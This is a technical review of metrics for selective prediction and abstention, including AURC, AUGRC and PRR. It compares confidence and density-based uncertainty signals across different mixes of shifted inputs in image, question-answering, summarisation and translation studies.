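*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. This is a reasonable summary for researchers who don't know how others will use their score, but a deployer usually knows more. If staff can check 30% of the answers, the system has to give the other 70% unchecked, so the relevant figure is the risk at 70% coverage, which is 14% with density and 29% with confidence.

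Other deployers start from an error rate they can tolerate and need to know how many questions the system can answer within it. If one wrong answer in five is acceptable, the system can answer 70% of questions using density and 50% using confidence. If the limit is one in ten, it can answer 30% using confidence and 10% using density. The winner changes with the tolerance, although the model, the signals and the test set are the same.

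A threshold that meets the target risk on a finite sample may miss it on new data, so Jürgens and colleagues use an algorithm that takes a target risk and a permitted probability of failure and returns a threshold. They report the threshold's coverage and check the actual risk on held-out data.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which evaluates clinical classifiers, reports a crossing in a real experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs a network several times with random parts switched off. A policy that does better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80% can have the better area under the curve and still be the wrong choice for a clinic that operates at 80%.

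A single operating point has the opposite weakness. At 90% coverage the two signals in the table look identical, and a small change in the threshold can change the result. Some studies therefore report both kinds of figure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, reports AURC and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports AURC and the coverage possible at a fixed accuracy.

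### How much should a confident mistake count?

A mistake at rank t enters the risk at every coverage from t/n upwards. It therefore adds this much to the AURC:

(1/n) × [1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n]

With ten answers ranked from most to least confident, a mistake at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the area under the risk-coverage curve, one at rank 2 adds 0.193 and one at rank 10 adds 0.010. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive the weights for a large test set in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. A mistake has weight −ln u, where u is the fraction of answers with higher confidence. The weight is 4.6 at the top 1% mark and 0.69 in the middle, and it averages one over the whole ranking.

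Traub, Bungert and colleagues object to these weights in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Ordinary risk divides the number of mistakes by the number of answers given, which is appropriate when the threshold is fixed and a user wants to know how far to trust an accepted answer. But when AURC averages this risk over all thresholds, they argue, a few confident mistakes dominate the average because they appear even at thresholds where few answers are given.

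Their alternative divides by all n inputs, including those the system declines. They call the result generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC:

AUGRC = (1/n) × Σ, for k from 1 to n, of (wrong answers among the first k) / n

AUGRC is the average rate of undetected mistakes per input. A mistake at rank t now adds (n − t + 1)/n², so the weights fall in equal steps, from 0.10 to 0.01 in the ten-answer case. When each answer is either right or wrong and the test set is large, AUGRC lies between 0 and ½. It equals half the chance that, of two randomly drawn answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence.

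In the last row of the ten-answer table, confidence has an AUGRC of (7 + 5 + 3 + 1)/100 = 0.16 and density has (9 + 3 + 2 + 1)/100 = 0.15. Density therefore wins on AUGRC, but it loses on AURC, where its only early mistake, at rank 2, makes up three quarters of its score.

Traub and colleagues also require that a metric improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays fixed. AURC does not meet this requirement. In a constructed case with 20 predictions, one system has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC. The same happened with two real classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One used DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining, and the other used entropy under Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and ranking, but dropout had the better AURC. Only four of the 446 DeepGamblers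 mistakes caused the first four peaks in its risk curve, up to about 27% coverage. Both systems made their most confident mistakes on ambiguous or wrongly labelled pictures, so AURC may magnify errors in the labels.

The main experiment covers six image datasets: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, house numbers and three collections of everyday objects and animals. Its 13 scores are:

- four from ordinary classifier outputs: top softmax probability, largest raw output, the latter after temperature scaling, and entropy
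- three from Monte Carlo dropout
- four from DeepGamblers training
- ConfidNet and a method by DeVries and Taylor, both of which train a network to estimate confidence

The researchers ranked the scores on 500 resamples of each test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. Some of these changes could come from tuning, because the researchers chose certain training settings separately for each metric. But when they used identical settings for both metrics, the DeepGamblers reservation score still rose from eighth to third on CIFAR-10, and the top softmax probability rose from fourth to second on a shifted version of the wildlife dataset.

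None of the 13 is a density signal, so the experiment can't show how often AUGRC would reverse a comparison between confidence and density. But when two signals score the same answers from the same model, accuracy is equal, and it follows from the formula that AUGRC ranks the signals exactly as AUROC does. The four kinds of pair and the crossover shares from the previous section therefore apply unchanged to AUGRC, but not to AURC or PRR, which aren't averages over pairs.

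AUGRC gives information beyond AUROC only when the classifiers being compared differ in accuracy. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, would leave accuracy out of the comparison because an ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than a single model, so its risk-coverage curve can be lower even if it is no better at spotting those mistakes. They compare scores by AUROC and by the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate. Traub and colleagues include accuracy because the choice of score can change the classifier itself, and a user benefits equally from a mistake avoided and a mistake caught. Their view is more convincing for choosing a whole system, but Bernhardt and colleagues have the cleaner test of which of two signals ranks better.

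There is also a case for weighting confident mistakes heavily. A person who reads only accepted answers cares about the error rate among those answers, and at low coverage one mistake raises it a lot. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a better AUROC doesn't guarantee a better area under the accuracy-coverage curve, so methods tuned for AUROC can lose selective accuracy. The same is true of AUGRC when the predictions are fixed. AUGRC suits an operator who counts undetected mistakes across all incoming requests.

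### Later use and a further objection

AUGRC has spread mainly in image classification. The software library TorchUncertainty includes it (*torch uncertainty.metrics.classification.AUGRC*). *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses it to compare classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images. It reports AUGRC on clean, altered and corrupted images, and on clean and altered images together. In one comparison, the existing method with the best AUGRC on the combined set was less accurate on altered images than some of its rivals. Recent work on language models still often uses the older metrics, such as AURC in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

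*UtilityBench* argues that AUGRC only partly solves the problem. AUGRC can use error measures other than right or wrong, but Traub and colleagues did not test it on mistakes with very different real-world consequences. UtilityBench awards one point for a right answer and gives each question its own penalty L for a wrong one, with a median penalty of two points. If declining an answerable question loses C points, the model should answer when its probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With C = 2, the model needs 50% confidence to answer a question with L = 5 and 86% to answer one with L = 20.

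Counting some mistakes more heavily than others can change the winner even at a fixed mix. In the original ten answers, with two mistakes of each kind, confidence wins with an AUGRC of 0.14 to density's 0.17. If each shifted mistake counts w times as much as an in-domain one, confidence scores (11w + 3)/100 and density (3w + 14)/100, so density wins once w exceeds about 1.4.

### Scales and cut-offs

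Even two values labelled AURC may not be comparable, because they may be on different scales. For the original ten answers, the AURC of confidence is 0.189 as a mean, 18.9 as a percentage, 189 on the thousandfold scale of Traub and colleagues and 1.886 as a sum. The scale can't change the winner on one dataset, but averaging sums across datasets of different sizes gives the larger ones more weight. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.risk_cov_curve* normalizes the risk curve by default, with an option to turn this off.

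On small test sets, AURC also depends on how the area is calculated. The error rate is undefined at zero coverage, so *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines from coverage 1/n to 1 and divides the area by the width of that range. For the ten answers, this would give AURCs of 0.187 and 0.298 instead of 0.189 and 0.289. The same paper warns that pooling predictions from five separately calibrated models can give an AURC quite different from the mean of the five models' AURCs. Pooling across models, like pooling across domains, creates new comparisons between answers.

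TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.scod_risk_coverage* defines an AURC that counts every shifted input as an error and every in-domain input as correct. This metric measures shift detection instead of error detection, so density would win on the original ten answers, with an AURC of 0.031 against 0.157.

Versions of PRR differ mainly in how much of the curve they cover. In LM-Polygraph, the open-source library behind the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* covers the full range of rejection rates by default. Users can set a lower maximum, such as 0.5, and the code then adds the limit to the metric's name. Vashurin and colleagues' definition has no cut-off.

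Papers differ in the range of rejection rates they use. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores over the full range, with code based on LM-Polygraph. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies language-model agents, stops at 50% rejection so that excessive rejection can't inflate the quality figures. The function-calling results above use the same limit.

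The choice of metric can reverse a result when the two signals' rejection curves cross. With one in-domain and three shifted mistakes, the full PRR is 0.63 for confidence and 0.50 for density. If the calculation stops at 50% rejection, as LM-Polygraph's code allows, confidence drops to 0.31 and density rises to 0.81. Stopping there excludes the low coverages, where density's early mistake lowered its score.

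Some cut-offs depend on the error rate. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) covers only the first 10% of the rejection curve for one speech dataset and the first 30% for another, to reflect the share of hallucinations in each. This makes sense if the aim is to reject about as many outputs as are faulty. But if researchers apply the same rule while varying the share of shifted inputs, each new mix changes both the errors and the part of the curve that the metric covers.

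## What happens when only the mix is varied?

The cleanest way to find a crossover share is to fix the model and its uncertainty scores, vary the share of shifted inputs in steps, and compare the scores at each step. Few researchers have done this. One of the closest attempts uses a question-answering model from 2020, and another uses image classifiers from 2022. Their accuracies are out of date, but the reasons one score overtakes another don't depend on the model's age.

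### Half familiar, half shifted

Kamath and colleagues compared the top softmax probability with two scores they trained. The calibrator predicts whether the model's answer is right, and the outlier detector predicts whether the question comes from SQuAD. Both are random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) and use the same seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. Both were trained on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from a second collection that the test set doesn't contain. Only the training label differs, so any gap between their results comes from detecting unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

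The results are averages over the 20 ways of choosing the second collection and the test collection. The PRRs and the last row don't appear in the paper, but follow from its accuracies and AURCs.

| Score | AURC (%) | PRR | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ordering | 9.64 | 1 | 75% | 67% |
| Calibrator | 18.47 | 0.71 | 56% | 29% |
| Top softmax probability | 20.54 | 0.64 | 48% | 21% |
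| Outlier detector | 24.23 | 0.52 | 38% | 14% |
| Perfect shift detector, random order within each collection | 25.5 | 0.48 | 51% | 0% |

Half of the questions are shifted, yet even a perfect shift detector would have a worse AURC than the top softmax probability. The detector would rank the SQuAD answers first, and 19% of those are wrong, so its risk would stay at 19% up to 50% coverage. The softmax ordering starts with the answers that have the highest probability, and its risk is still only 10% at 21% coverage. The model also gets 39% of the shifted questions right on average, and a shift detector can't separate those from the wrong answers.

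The perfect detector beats softmax in the 80% column only because the model's accuracy on SQuAD is 81%, just above the target. At a 90% target, the perfect detector could answer almost no questions. The real outlier detector probably misclassified the origin of some questions, since it reached only 38% coverage at the 80% target. Its softmax features must also have helped it rank answers within a dataset, or it could not have reached 14% coverage at the 90% target.

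The calibrator's advantage over softmax comes mostly from SQuAD questions. The reported coverages imply that, at 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered about 3,030 of the 4,000 SQuAD questions, while softmax answered 2,380. They answered almost the same number of shifted questions, about 1,450 for the calibrator and 1,480 for softmax. The softmax threshold had to be strict to exclude overconfident mistakes on shifted questions, so it also excluded many correct SQuAD answers. At that threshold, 92% of softmax's SQuAD answers were correct, compared with only 58% of its answers to shifted questions.

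Much of this improvement depends on passage length. Without that feature, the calibrator's AURC rises from 18.47 to 19.79, which removes about 1.3 points of its 2.1-point lead. Kamath and colleagues suggest that passage length helps because long passages contain more candidate answers and because length differs a lot between collections. Without the softmax probabilities, the calibrator has only the two lengths, and its AURC of 26.41 is close to the perfect shift detector's.

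A better confidence signal can also close the gap. Averaging the answer's probability over 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout gave an AURC of 18.35, slightly better than the calibrator's. An even mix therefore doesn't determine whether confidence or shift detection wins, because some confidence signals are much better than others.

### From all SQuAD to all shifted

Kamath and colleagues then varied the share of shifted inputs in the test set from 0% to 100%. The calibrator's advantage in AURC over the top softmax probability was close to zero at both ends and largest in between.

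At either end, all the questions come from one kind of source, so knowing the source is worthless. The benefit of that knowledge at other mixes is easy to calculate. Let e_I be the error rate on in-domain questions and e_S the error rate on shifted ones. Compared with random rejection, a perfect shift detector that orders each domain at random lowers the AURC by

(e_S − e_I) × (1 − π) × ln(1/(1 − π))

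With the average error rates in this experiment, 19% and 61%, the reduction is 4.0 percentage points at a shifted share of 10%, 14.6 at 50% and 9.7 at 90%. It peaks at 15.5 points when 63% of the questions are shifted. The top softmax probability already captures part of this benefit, because it tends to be lower on shifted questions. The calibrator can add only the rest, so its lead at an even mix is 2.1 points rather than 14.6.

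The ranking of the calibrator and softmax does not clearly reverse anywhere in the sweep. The calibrator's features include the softmax probabilities, so it can rank answers much as softmax does when the source of a question is uninformative. A density signal does not use those probabilities and would do worse than softmax at the SQuAD end of the sweep.

Kamath and colleagues changed the mix in the calibrator's training data along with the mix in the test, so each point on the curve comes from a different calibrator, trained for the correct share of shifted inputs. A deployer who guessed that share wrongly might gain less. The result also depends on having no examples from the new domain. When the researchers allowed training on the same collection that the test used, retraining the question-answering model and using its softmax probability gave an AURC of 16.35, better than the calibrator's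 17.87.

### A sweep with images

Xia and Bouganis kept the classifier and the scores fixed. Their main classifier, a ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 200 ImageNet classes and gets 19.01% of in-domain images wrong. The shifted inputs were nine sets of images from outside those classes, so every answer on them counts as wrong. They added different numbers of shifted images to the full in-domain test set and measured the area under a curve of risk against recall, where recall is the fraction of right answers that the system keeps. They also reported the risk at 95% recall.

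In a second sweep, they held the mix at one half and varied the relative penalties for the two failures. The penalty was β for accepting an in-domain mistake and 1 − β for accepting a shifted image.

Both sweeps had the same pattern. The top softmax probability did best when in-domain mistakes dominated the risk because they were common or heavily penalized. As shifted images became more important, other scores came closer to its performance and sometimes did better. SIRC, a hybrid score the researchers designed for this task, improved on softmax most consistently.

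The result depended on how much the shifted images resembled the training classes. Xia and Bouganis used this resemblance to put four sets in a "close" group and four in a "far" group. The energy score and a score called ViM clearly beat softmax on the far group when shifted images were common, but lost to it on the close group at every mix.

ViM adds the energy score to a residual, which measures how much of an image's embedding lies outside the directions in which the training embeddings mostly vary. It is therefore part density signal and part classifier output. The paper reports AUROCs for each kind of mistake, so the crossover formula for shifted inputs that are always wrong, π* = eg/(eg + h), can be applied to it. For ViM, softmax's lead on in-domain mistakes is g = 90.41 − 80.62 = 9.79 points. ViM's lead on shifted images, averaged over the nine sets, is h = 92.34 − 91.00 = 1.34 points.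 This gives

π* = (0.1901 × 9.79) / (0.1901 × 9.79 + 1.34) = 58%

The same calculation, applied to the published AUROCs for each set, gives the crossover shares below. Xia and Bouganis do not report these shares.

| Shifted images | Group | ViM's lead on shifted images (points) | ViM overtakes softmax at | Energy overtakes softmax at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes similar to the training classes | close | −6.69 | never | never |
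| Caltech-45, objects | close | −0.59 | never | 61% |
| Openimage-O, varied photographs | close | −0.08 | never | never |
| iNaturalist, plants and animals | close | −4.10 | never | never |
| Textures | far | +5.58 | 25% | 39% |
| Colonoscopy, video frames | far | −1.33 | never | 47% |
| Colorectal, tissue slides | far | +3.18 | 37% | 27% |
| Random noise | far | +10.49 | 15% | 22% |
| ImageNet-O, images chosen to fool a classifier | neither | +5.56 | 25% | never |
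| Average of the nine sets | | +1.34 | 58% | 60% |

The average crossover is sensitive to small changes in ViM's lead because h is small. If ViM's average lead were half a point smaller, the crossover would move to 69%, and if it were half a point larger, to 50%. The 15% crossover for noise is much less sensitive. On an average shift, ViM can beat softmax by at most 1.3 points of AUROC, even when all the wrong answers come from shifted images, but it can trail by nearly ten when none do.

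Measuring the mix by the share of inputs that are shifted, rather than the share of wrong answers they cause, can make the threshold at which the winning signal changes look lower than it is. When 58% of the inputs are shifted, they cause 88% of the wrong answers, because the classifier gets all of them wrong but only 19% of the in-domain images. On noise, ViM overtakes softmax once shifted images cause 48% of the wrong answers.

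These crossovers also depend on the metric. At 95% recall, every score keeps the same number of correct answers, so the one that accepts fewer mistakes has the lower risk. Softmax accepts 52% of in-domain mistakes and 43% of shifted images on average, while ViM accepts 78% and 38%. The two tie at a shifted share of 49%, compared with 58% under AUROC. On noise, where softmax accepts 57% of the images and ViM accepts 0.3%, they tie at 8%.

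The harm done by each kind of mistake affects the comparison in the same way as its frequency. If we weight each pair in the AUROC by the harm of its mistake, the tie condition becomes (1 − π)β × eg = π(1 − β) × h. At an even mix of ordinary images and the average shift, ViM wins only if accepting a shifted image is at least 1.4 times as harmful as accepting an in-domain mistake. On noise, softmax wins only if accepting an in-domain mistake is more than 5.6 times as harmful as accepting a shifted image.

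### Near and far depend on the network

Close and far groups differ because distance from the training data affects h, and in the formula a larger h lowers the crossover. Classes that resemble the training classes tend to produce similar embeddings, so a density signal has little basis for telling the two apart.

But inputs that look far from the training data to a person aren't always far by a network's measures. Colonoscopy frames look nothing like photographs of everyday objects, yet ViM never overtakes softmax on them. Its residual part has an AUROC of only 38% there, so a correctly classified photograph usually lies further outside the main training directions than a colonoscopy frame does. The energy part separates the frames well, and the energy score alone would overtake softmax at 47%. On ImageNet-O, the residual part separates the inputs well and the energy part does so poorly.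 A label such as "far shift" therefore can't be used to predict a crossover share without knowing which signal it refers to.

The residual alone is a purer density signal than ViM, but it performs much worse. Its AUROC on in-domain mistakes is 48%, slightly worse than chance. Of the nine shifted sets, it beats softmax only on noise, where the derived crossover is 80%. Most of ViM's usefulness thus depends on combining the residual with the logits.

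*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests more density signals on in-domain images mixed with either near or far shifts. It counts every accepted shifted image as a mistake and averages the risk over the fraction of in-domain images accepted. The table gives this version of AURC, multiplied by 1,000. KNN is the distance to the nearest training embeddings.

| Training data and classifier | Shift | Softmax | KNN | ViM | Mahalanobis |
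|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | near | **203** | 221 | 271 | 340 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | far | 368 | **347** | 359 | 465 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | near | **241** | 261 | 300 | 252 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | far | **98** | 103 | 140 | 99 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, softmax wins on near shifts but loses to KNN and ViM on far ones. On ImageNet, it beats all three density-based scores on both near and far shifts, although Mahalanobis distance comes within about one unit on far shifts. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings using both in-domain and shifted validation images, which helped the density-based scores. The near and far sets also differ in size, so the share of shifted inputs changes along with the kind of shift, and either could have changed the winner on CIFAR-100.

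How well a density signal suits a particular shift can matter more than how large the shift is. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, mixed ImageNet photographs with an equal number of artificially corrupted ones. Mahalanobis distance was the best of 18 methods at telling the two apart at corruption level two of five. The researchers had fitted it for that level, and its advantage disappeared at level three, even though those images are further from the originals. It was also the only method that couldn't rank in-domain answers by correctness.

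The other methods' AUROC for separating right from wrong answers stayed almost constant from the clean images to corruption level five, even though accuracy fell from about 78% to less than 25%. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, that AUROC fell along with accuracy. In the pair formula, a harder shift can therefore lower confidence's performance within the shifted domain on one dataset and leave it unchanged on another, so crossover shares from CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to larger tasks.

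### Testing each source of failure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues for judging scores on every source of failure a classifier may face. Someone who wants to avoid silent mistakes has no reason to care whether a mistake came from an ambiguous image of a known class, a blurred image or an object of an unknown class. Yet researchers had divided the problem among four fields, each with its own metrics and competing methods, and most tests covered either unshifted data or new classes.

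The paper especially criticizes tests that reward a score for detecting outliers instead of mistakes, partly because it is unclear what counts as an outlier when the shift is milder. If a classifier of apes and bears is shown an unfamiliar breed of ape and still labels it an ape, the prediction is correct, so there is no failure to detect.

The researchers built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, with six image-classification tasks, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Besides ordinary test sets, it contains new subclasses of known classes, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, and entirely new classes. They ran 12 scores on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers, a newer type of network. Only the transformer comparison includes Mahalanobis distance. These are its AURCs for transformers trained on CIFAR-100, multiplied by 1,000:

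| Test | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | **14.2** | 21.4 |
| New subclasses | **70.0** | 158 |
| Corrupted images | **69.0** | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | **219** |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | **222** |
| House numbers | **456** | 470 |

Softmax also beat Mahalanobis distance on the unshifted test sets of the other five tasks, and on new subclasses and corruption wherever the benchmark tested them. Across both types of network, a softmax-based score was best or nearly best on everything except new classes. Mahalanobis distance often won on new classes, but it lost on house numbers, which are very different from CIFAR-100's animals and objects, and on unfamiliar species in the wildlife photographs.

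These results show which signal does better on each source of failure, but not the mix at which the winner changes. For new classes, the researchers removed all in-domain mistakes to keep the test focused. That leaves only pairs of a right in-domain answer and a wrong shifted one, which favour density most. With no in-domain mistakes, the crossover formula gives a π* of zero whenever density has any lead on these pairs. A density signal that wins this test could still lose on a mixture that includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which is the case the paper's own argument addresses.

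FD-Shifts also found a numerical problem that can change which signal wins on the same data. Very confident predictions have top probabilities so close to one that a computer may round them to exactly one, which erases their order. This matters more for models that are more accurate and confident. With the transformer on CIFAR-10 and the usual 32-bit arithmetic, rounding affected 82% of predictions and raised softmax's AURC to 3.5 on the thousandfold scale, worse than Mahalanobis distance at 1.5. With 64-bit arithmetic, softmax scored 0.95 and won.

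### Language models since 2025

Recent work on language models has mostly varied the dataset, the task or the data used to train the score, rather than the share of shifted inputs in the test set. Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of their 46 scores changed substantially across four tasks and three models. But their tasks range from one-line answers to long articles, and each has its own definition of an error, so the mix of errors is only one of several possible causes of the change.

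*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tests how well probes work as the test data moves further from their training data. Probes are small models that learn to predict errors from a language model's internal state. They did well on familiar data but mostly failed elsewhere. Hybrids that combined a probe with an untrained score kept their advantage under small shifts but lost it under larger ones. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, no method had a PRR above 0.35 at the larger shifts.

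Outside the training domain, only one method ever beat answer probability. It was a hybrid based partly on Mahalanobis distance, and it won with Llama when its training data included several related datasets but not the one in the test. Answer probability's strong results fit the invented example, where confidence did best again once nearly all inputs were shifted.

The reanalysis by Movahhedrad and colleagues comes closest to a sweep on a language model, but none of its four tasks was a shifted domain for the density signal. No one seems to have fitted a density signal to one domain of a current text generator and then added other domains to the test set in measured amounts.

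## Which signal wins when text generation is tested on several domains?

For text generation, the main evidence comes from tests that merge several datasets in one fixed mix, instead of varying the mix in steps. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on a summariser and a translator in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Both models are small and old by present standards, but each has a clear training domain, so shifted inputs are easy to identify. This is harder for a large language model whose training data covers much of the web.

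### Two models outside their training domains

The summariser was a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on BBC News articles with very short summaries. The researchers tested it on near shifts (articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and a collection of 38 news publications) and far shifts (Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues). For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted", which human raters gave the lowest possible score.

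The translation model was trained on English-French sentence pairs released for a 2015 translation competition. Its ten test sets were a held-out sample from the training domain, three sets of news and news discussions, five specialist collections (law, medicine, the Koran, IT and subtitles) and one set of Reddit comments.

Each example has two embeddings. The input embedding averages the network's final encoder vectors over the source text, and the output embedding averages the final decoder vectors over the text the model writes. Either one can give a Mahalanobis distance to the training domain. But a text can also be unusual in ways that have little to do with its domain. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which some of the same researchers had introduced for classifiers in 2021, corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a broad background sample:

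RMD(x) = MD(x, training domain) − MD(x, background)

Here MD is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single bell-shaped distribution, which the researchers fit once to the training domain and once to general web text. A negative value means that the text lies closer to the training domain than to the background. The invented numbers below show how the subtraction can change an ordering:

| Text | Distance to BBC News | Distance to web text | Relative distance |
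|---|---|---|---|
| BBC article with an odd layout | 42 | 46 | −4 |
| Chat dialogue | 39 | 31 | +8 |

Plain distance gives the BBC article more uncertainty, while relative distance gives the dialogue more.

For outputs, the training-domain distribution comes from reference summaries or translations, and the background distribution comes from the model's own outputs on web text. Ren and colleagues note that the model's outputs on web text may contain more of the flaws that appear when a model is used outside its training domain. The output distance can therefore reflect flawed writing as well as an unfamiliar topic.

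Both versions detect shift far better than perplexity. Output relative distance gave a random shifted summary a higher score than a random BBC one 96% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the dataset. Perplexity did so 80% to 91% of the time on far shifts but only 42% of the time on CNN and Daily Mail articles, so it was usually lower there than on BBC articles, the kind the model was trained on.

### Human ratings of summaries

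To test abstention, the researchers had people rate 400 summaries from one to five, 100 from each of four datasets. Three people rated each summary, and the researchers used the median rating. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the fraction of summary pairs that a score orders the same way as these ratings, minus the fraction it orders the opposite way, adjusted for ties. When answers are either right or wrong and pairs of equal quality are left out, τ equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the earlier reasoning about kinds of pair still applies.

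The combined score in the last column is the percentile-rank sum. It replaces each summary's perplexity and output distance with percentile ranks and adds them:

PR_sum = 100 × (rank by perplexity)/N + 100 × (rank by distance)/N

In a batch of 400 summaries, one that ranks 300th by perplexity and 100th by distance has percentile ranks of 75 and 25, which add up to a score of 100. Using percentile ranks puts the two signals on the same scale, but each rank depends on the other outputs in the batch.

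| Dataset | Mean rating (maximum 1) | Perplexity | Input distance | Output distance | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News (in-domain) | 0.70 | **0.256** | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.62 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 | **0.350** |
| Reddit stories | 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.017 | **0.214** | 0.168 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.38 | 0.068 | 0.133 | **0.314** | 0.237 |
| All four merged | | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 | **0.415** |

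Perplexity is clearly the better single signal on BBC articles, but both distances do better than perplexity on the merged set. The rank sum has the highest correlation on the merged set and nearly matches perplexity on BBC articles.

Merging four datasets of equal size makes the shifted share 75%. Three quarters of all pairs then compare summaries from different datasets, and only 6% compare two BBC summaries. Average ratings fall from 0.70 on BBC News to 0.38 on chat dialogues, so a score can do well on the merged set just by separating the datasets. Input distance does little more than that. Its correlation with quality is almost zero within three of the four datasets but 0.336 overall. If ties are equally common in all kinds of pair, the table implies that the average τ for pairs from different datasets is about 0.44 for input distance, 0.45 for output distance and 0.35 for perplexity.

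Output distance also ranks summaries within the two far datasets better than perplexity does. It would therefore probably keep its lead on a test made up entirely of Reddit stories and dialogues, unlike density in the earlier invented example, which lost again once nearly all inputs were shifted.

The signals must tie at some shifted share between 0% and 75%, but Ren and colleagues did not test the mixes in between. If output distance has the same lead on all pairs that cross datasets, and the three shifted datasets are mixed in equal parts, the table implies a crossover at a shifted share of roughly 42%. Each correlation within a dataset is based on only 100 summaries and has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the true crossover could easily be 30% or 50%.

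The best shift detector that Ren and colleagues tested was one of the worst scores for abstention. It was a classifier trained to separate embeddings of BBC text from embeddings of web text. Using input embeddings, it ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as more shifted than BBC ones 99.7% of the time, against 83% for relative distance. But on the merged summaries, its correlation with quality was only 0.233. It gave near and far shifts similarly high scores, although people rated the CNN and Daily Mail summaries almost as highly as the BBC ones. Relative distance scored the near shifts between the BBC articles and the far shifts, which matches the order of their quality.

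The reversal depends partly on the measure of quality. With human ratings, the area under the curve of average quality against the share of summaries withheld was 0.474 for output distance and 0.458 for perplexity (higher is better). With ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, both had 0.221. Ren and colleagues rely mainly on the human ratings because reference summaries differ in style between datasets. A one-sentence BBC-style summary will share few words with a longer CNN reference even if it is good.

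### Translations, and a shifted domain that was easier

For translation, the researchers measured quality with BLEURT, a trained model that compares a translation with a reference. With 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the ten test sets, nine tenths of the inputs came from outside the held-out sample, yet perplexity still had a higher correlation with quality than distance did:

| Score | Held-out training domain | All ten sets merged |
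|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input relative distance | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output relative distance | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Rank sum of perplexity and input distance | **0.321** | **0.361** |

A high share of shifted inputs is therefore not enough for density to win. Perplexity had a correlation of at least 0.22 within every set, including the Koran and the subtitles, while the correlation for input distance ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. Perplexity also did better on pairs drawn from two different sets, with an implied average of 0.28 against 0.21 for input distance.

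Perplexity gives better average quality until the system withholds about 65% of the translations, and input distance gives better quality after that. The areas under the two curves are almost the same, at 0.627 and 0.623. Ren and colleagues suggest that distance is better at removing far shifts and perplexity at removing near ones. But if so, distance should help most at the start, when the system withholds translations of only the most unusual inputs.

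The scores for each domain suggest another explanation. Sentences from the medical, IT and subtitle collections usually had lower perplexity than in-domain sentences, although their translations were worse on average. A system that keeps only the third of translations with the lowest perplexity would therefore keep many from these collections. Distance marks all three domains as shifted, so a system that uses it withholds their translations earlier.

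None of the scores detected the shift in the law collection. The best AUROC for telling law from in-domain text was 0.511, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Input relative distance had an AUROC of 0.389, so it usually placed legal sentences closer to the training domain than it placed in-domain sentences. The likely reason is vocabulary overlap, since 48.8% of the distinct words in the law sample also occurred in the training sample, compared with 45.4% for the held-out in-domain text.

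This failure to detect shift helped abstention, because the model translated legal text better than any other domain, with an average BLEURT of 0.78 against 0.67 on held-out text. A perfect shift detector would have withheld those translations. A dataset's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its inputs are shifted in a way that matters, and counting law towards the shifted share would overstate how much density could gain.

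### Distance scores in language-model benchmarks

Density signals looked much worse in later benchmarks with larger, general-purpose models. Vashurin and colleagues tested these signals on four question-answering datasets with two base models. The table gives PRRs averaged over the four datasets and PRRs for GSM8K, the school mathematics set. The hybrid is the 2023 method that uses the confidence rank alone for familiar inputs.

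| Score | Stable LM 2 12B, mean | Mistral 7B, mean | Stable LM 2 12B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
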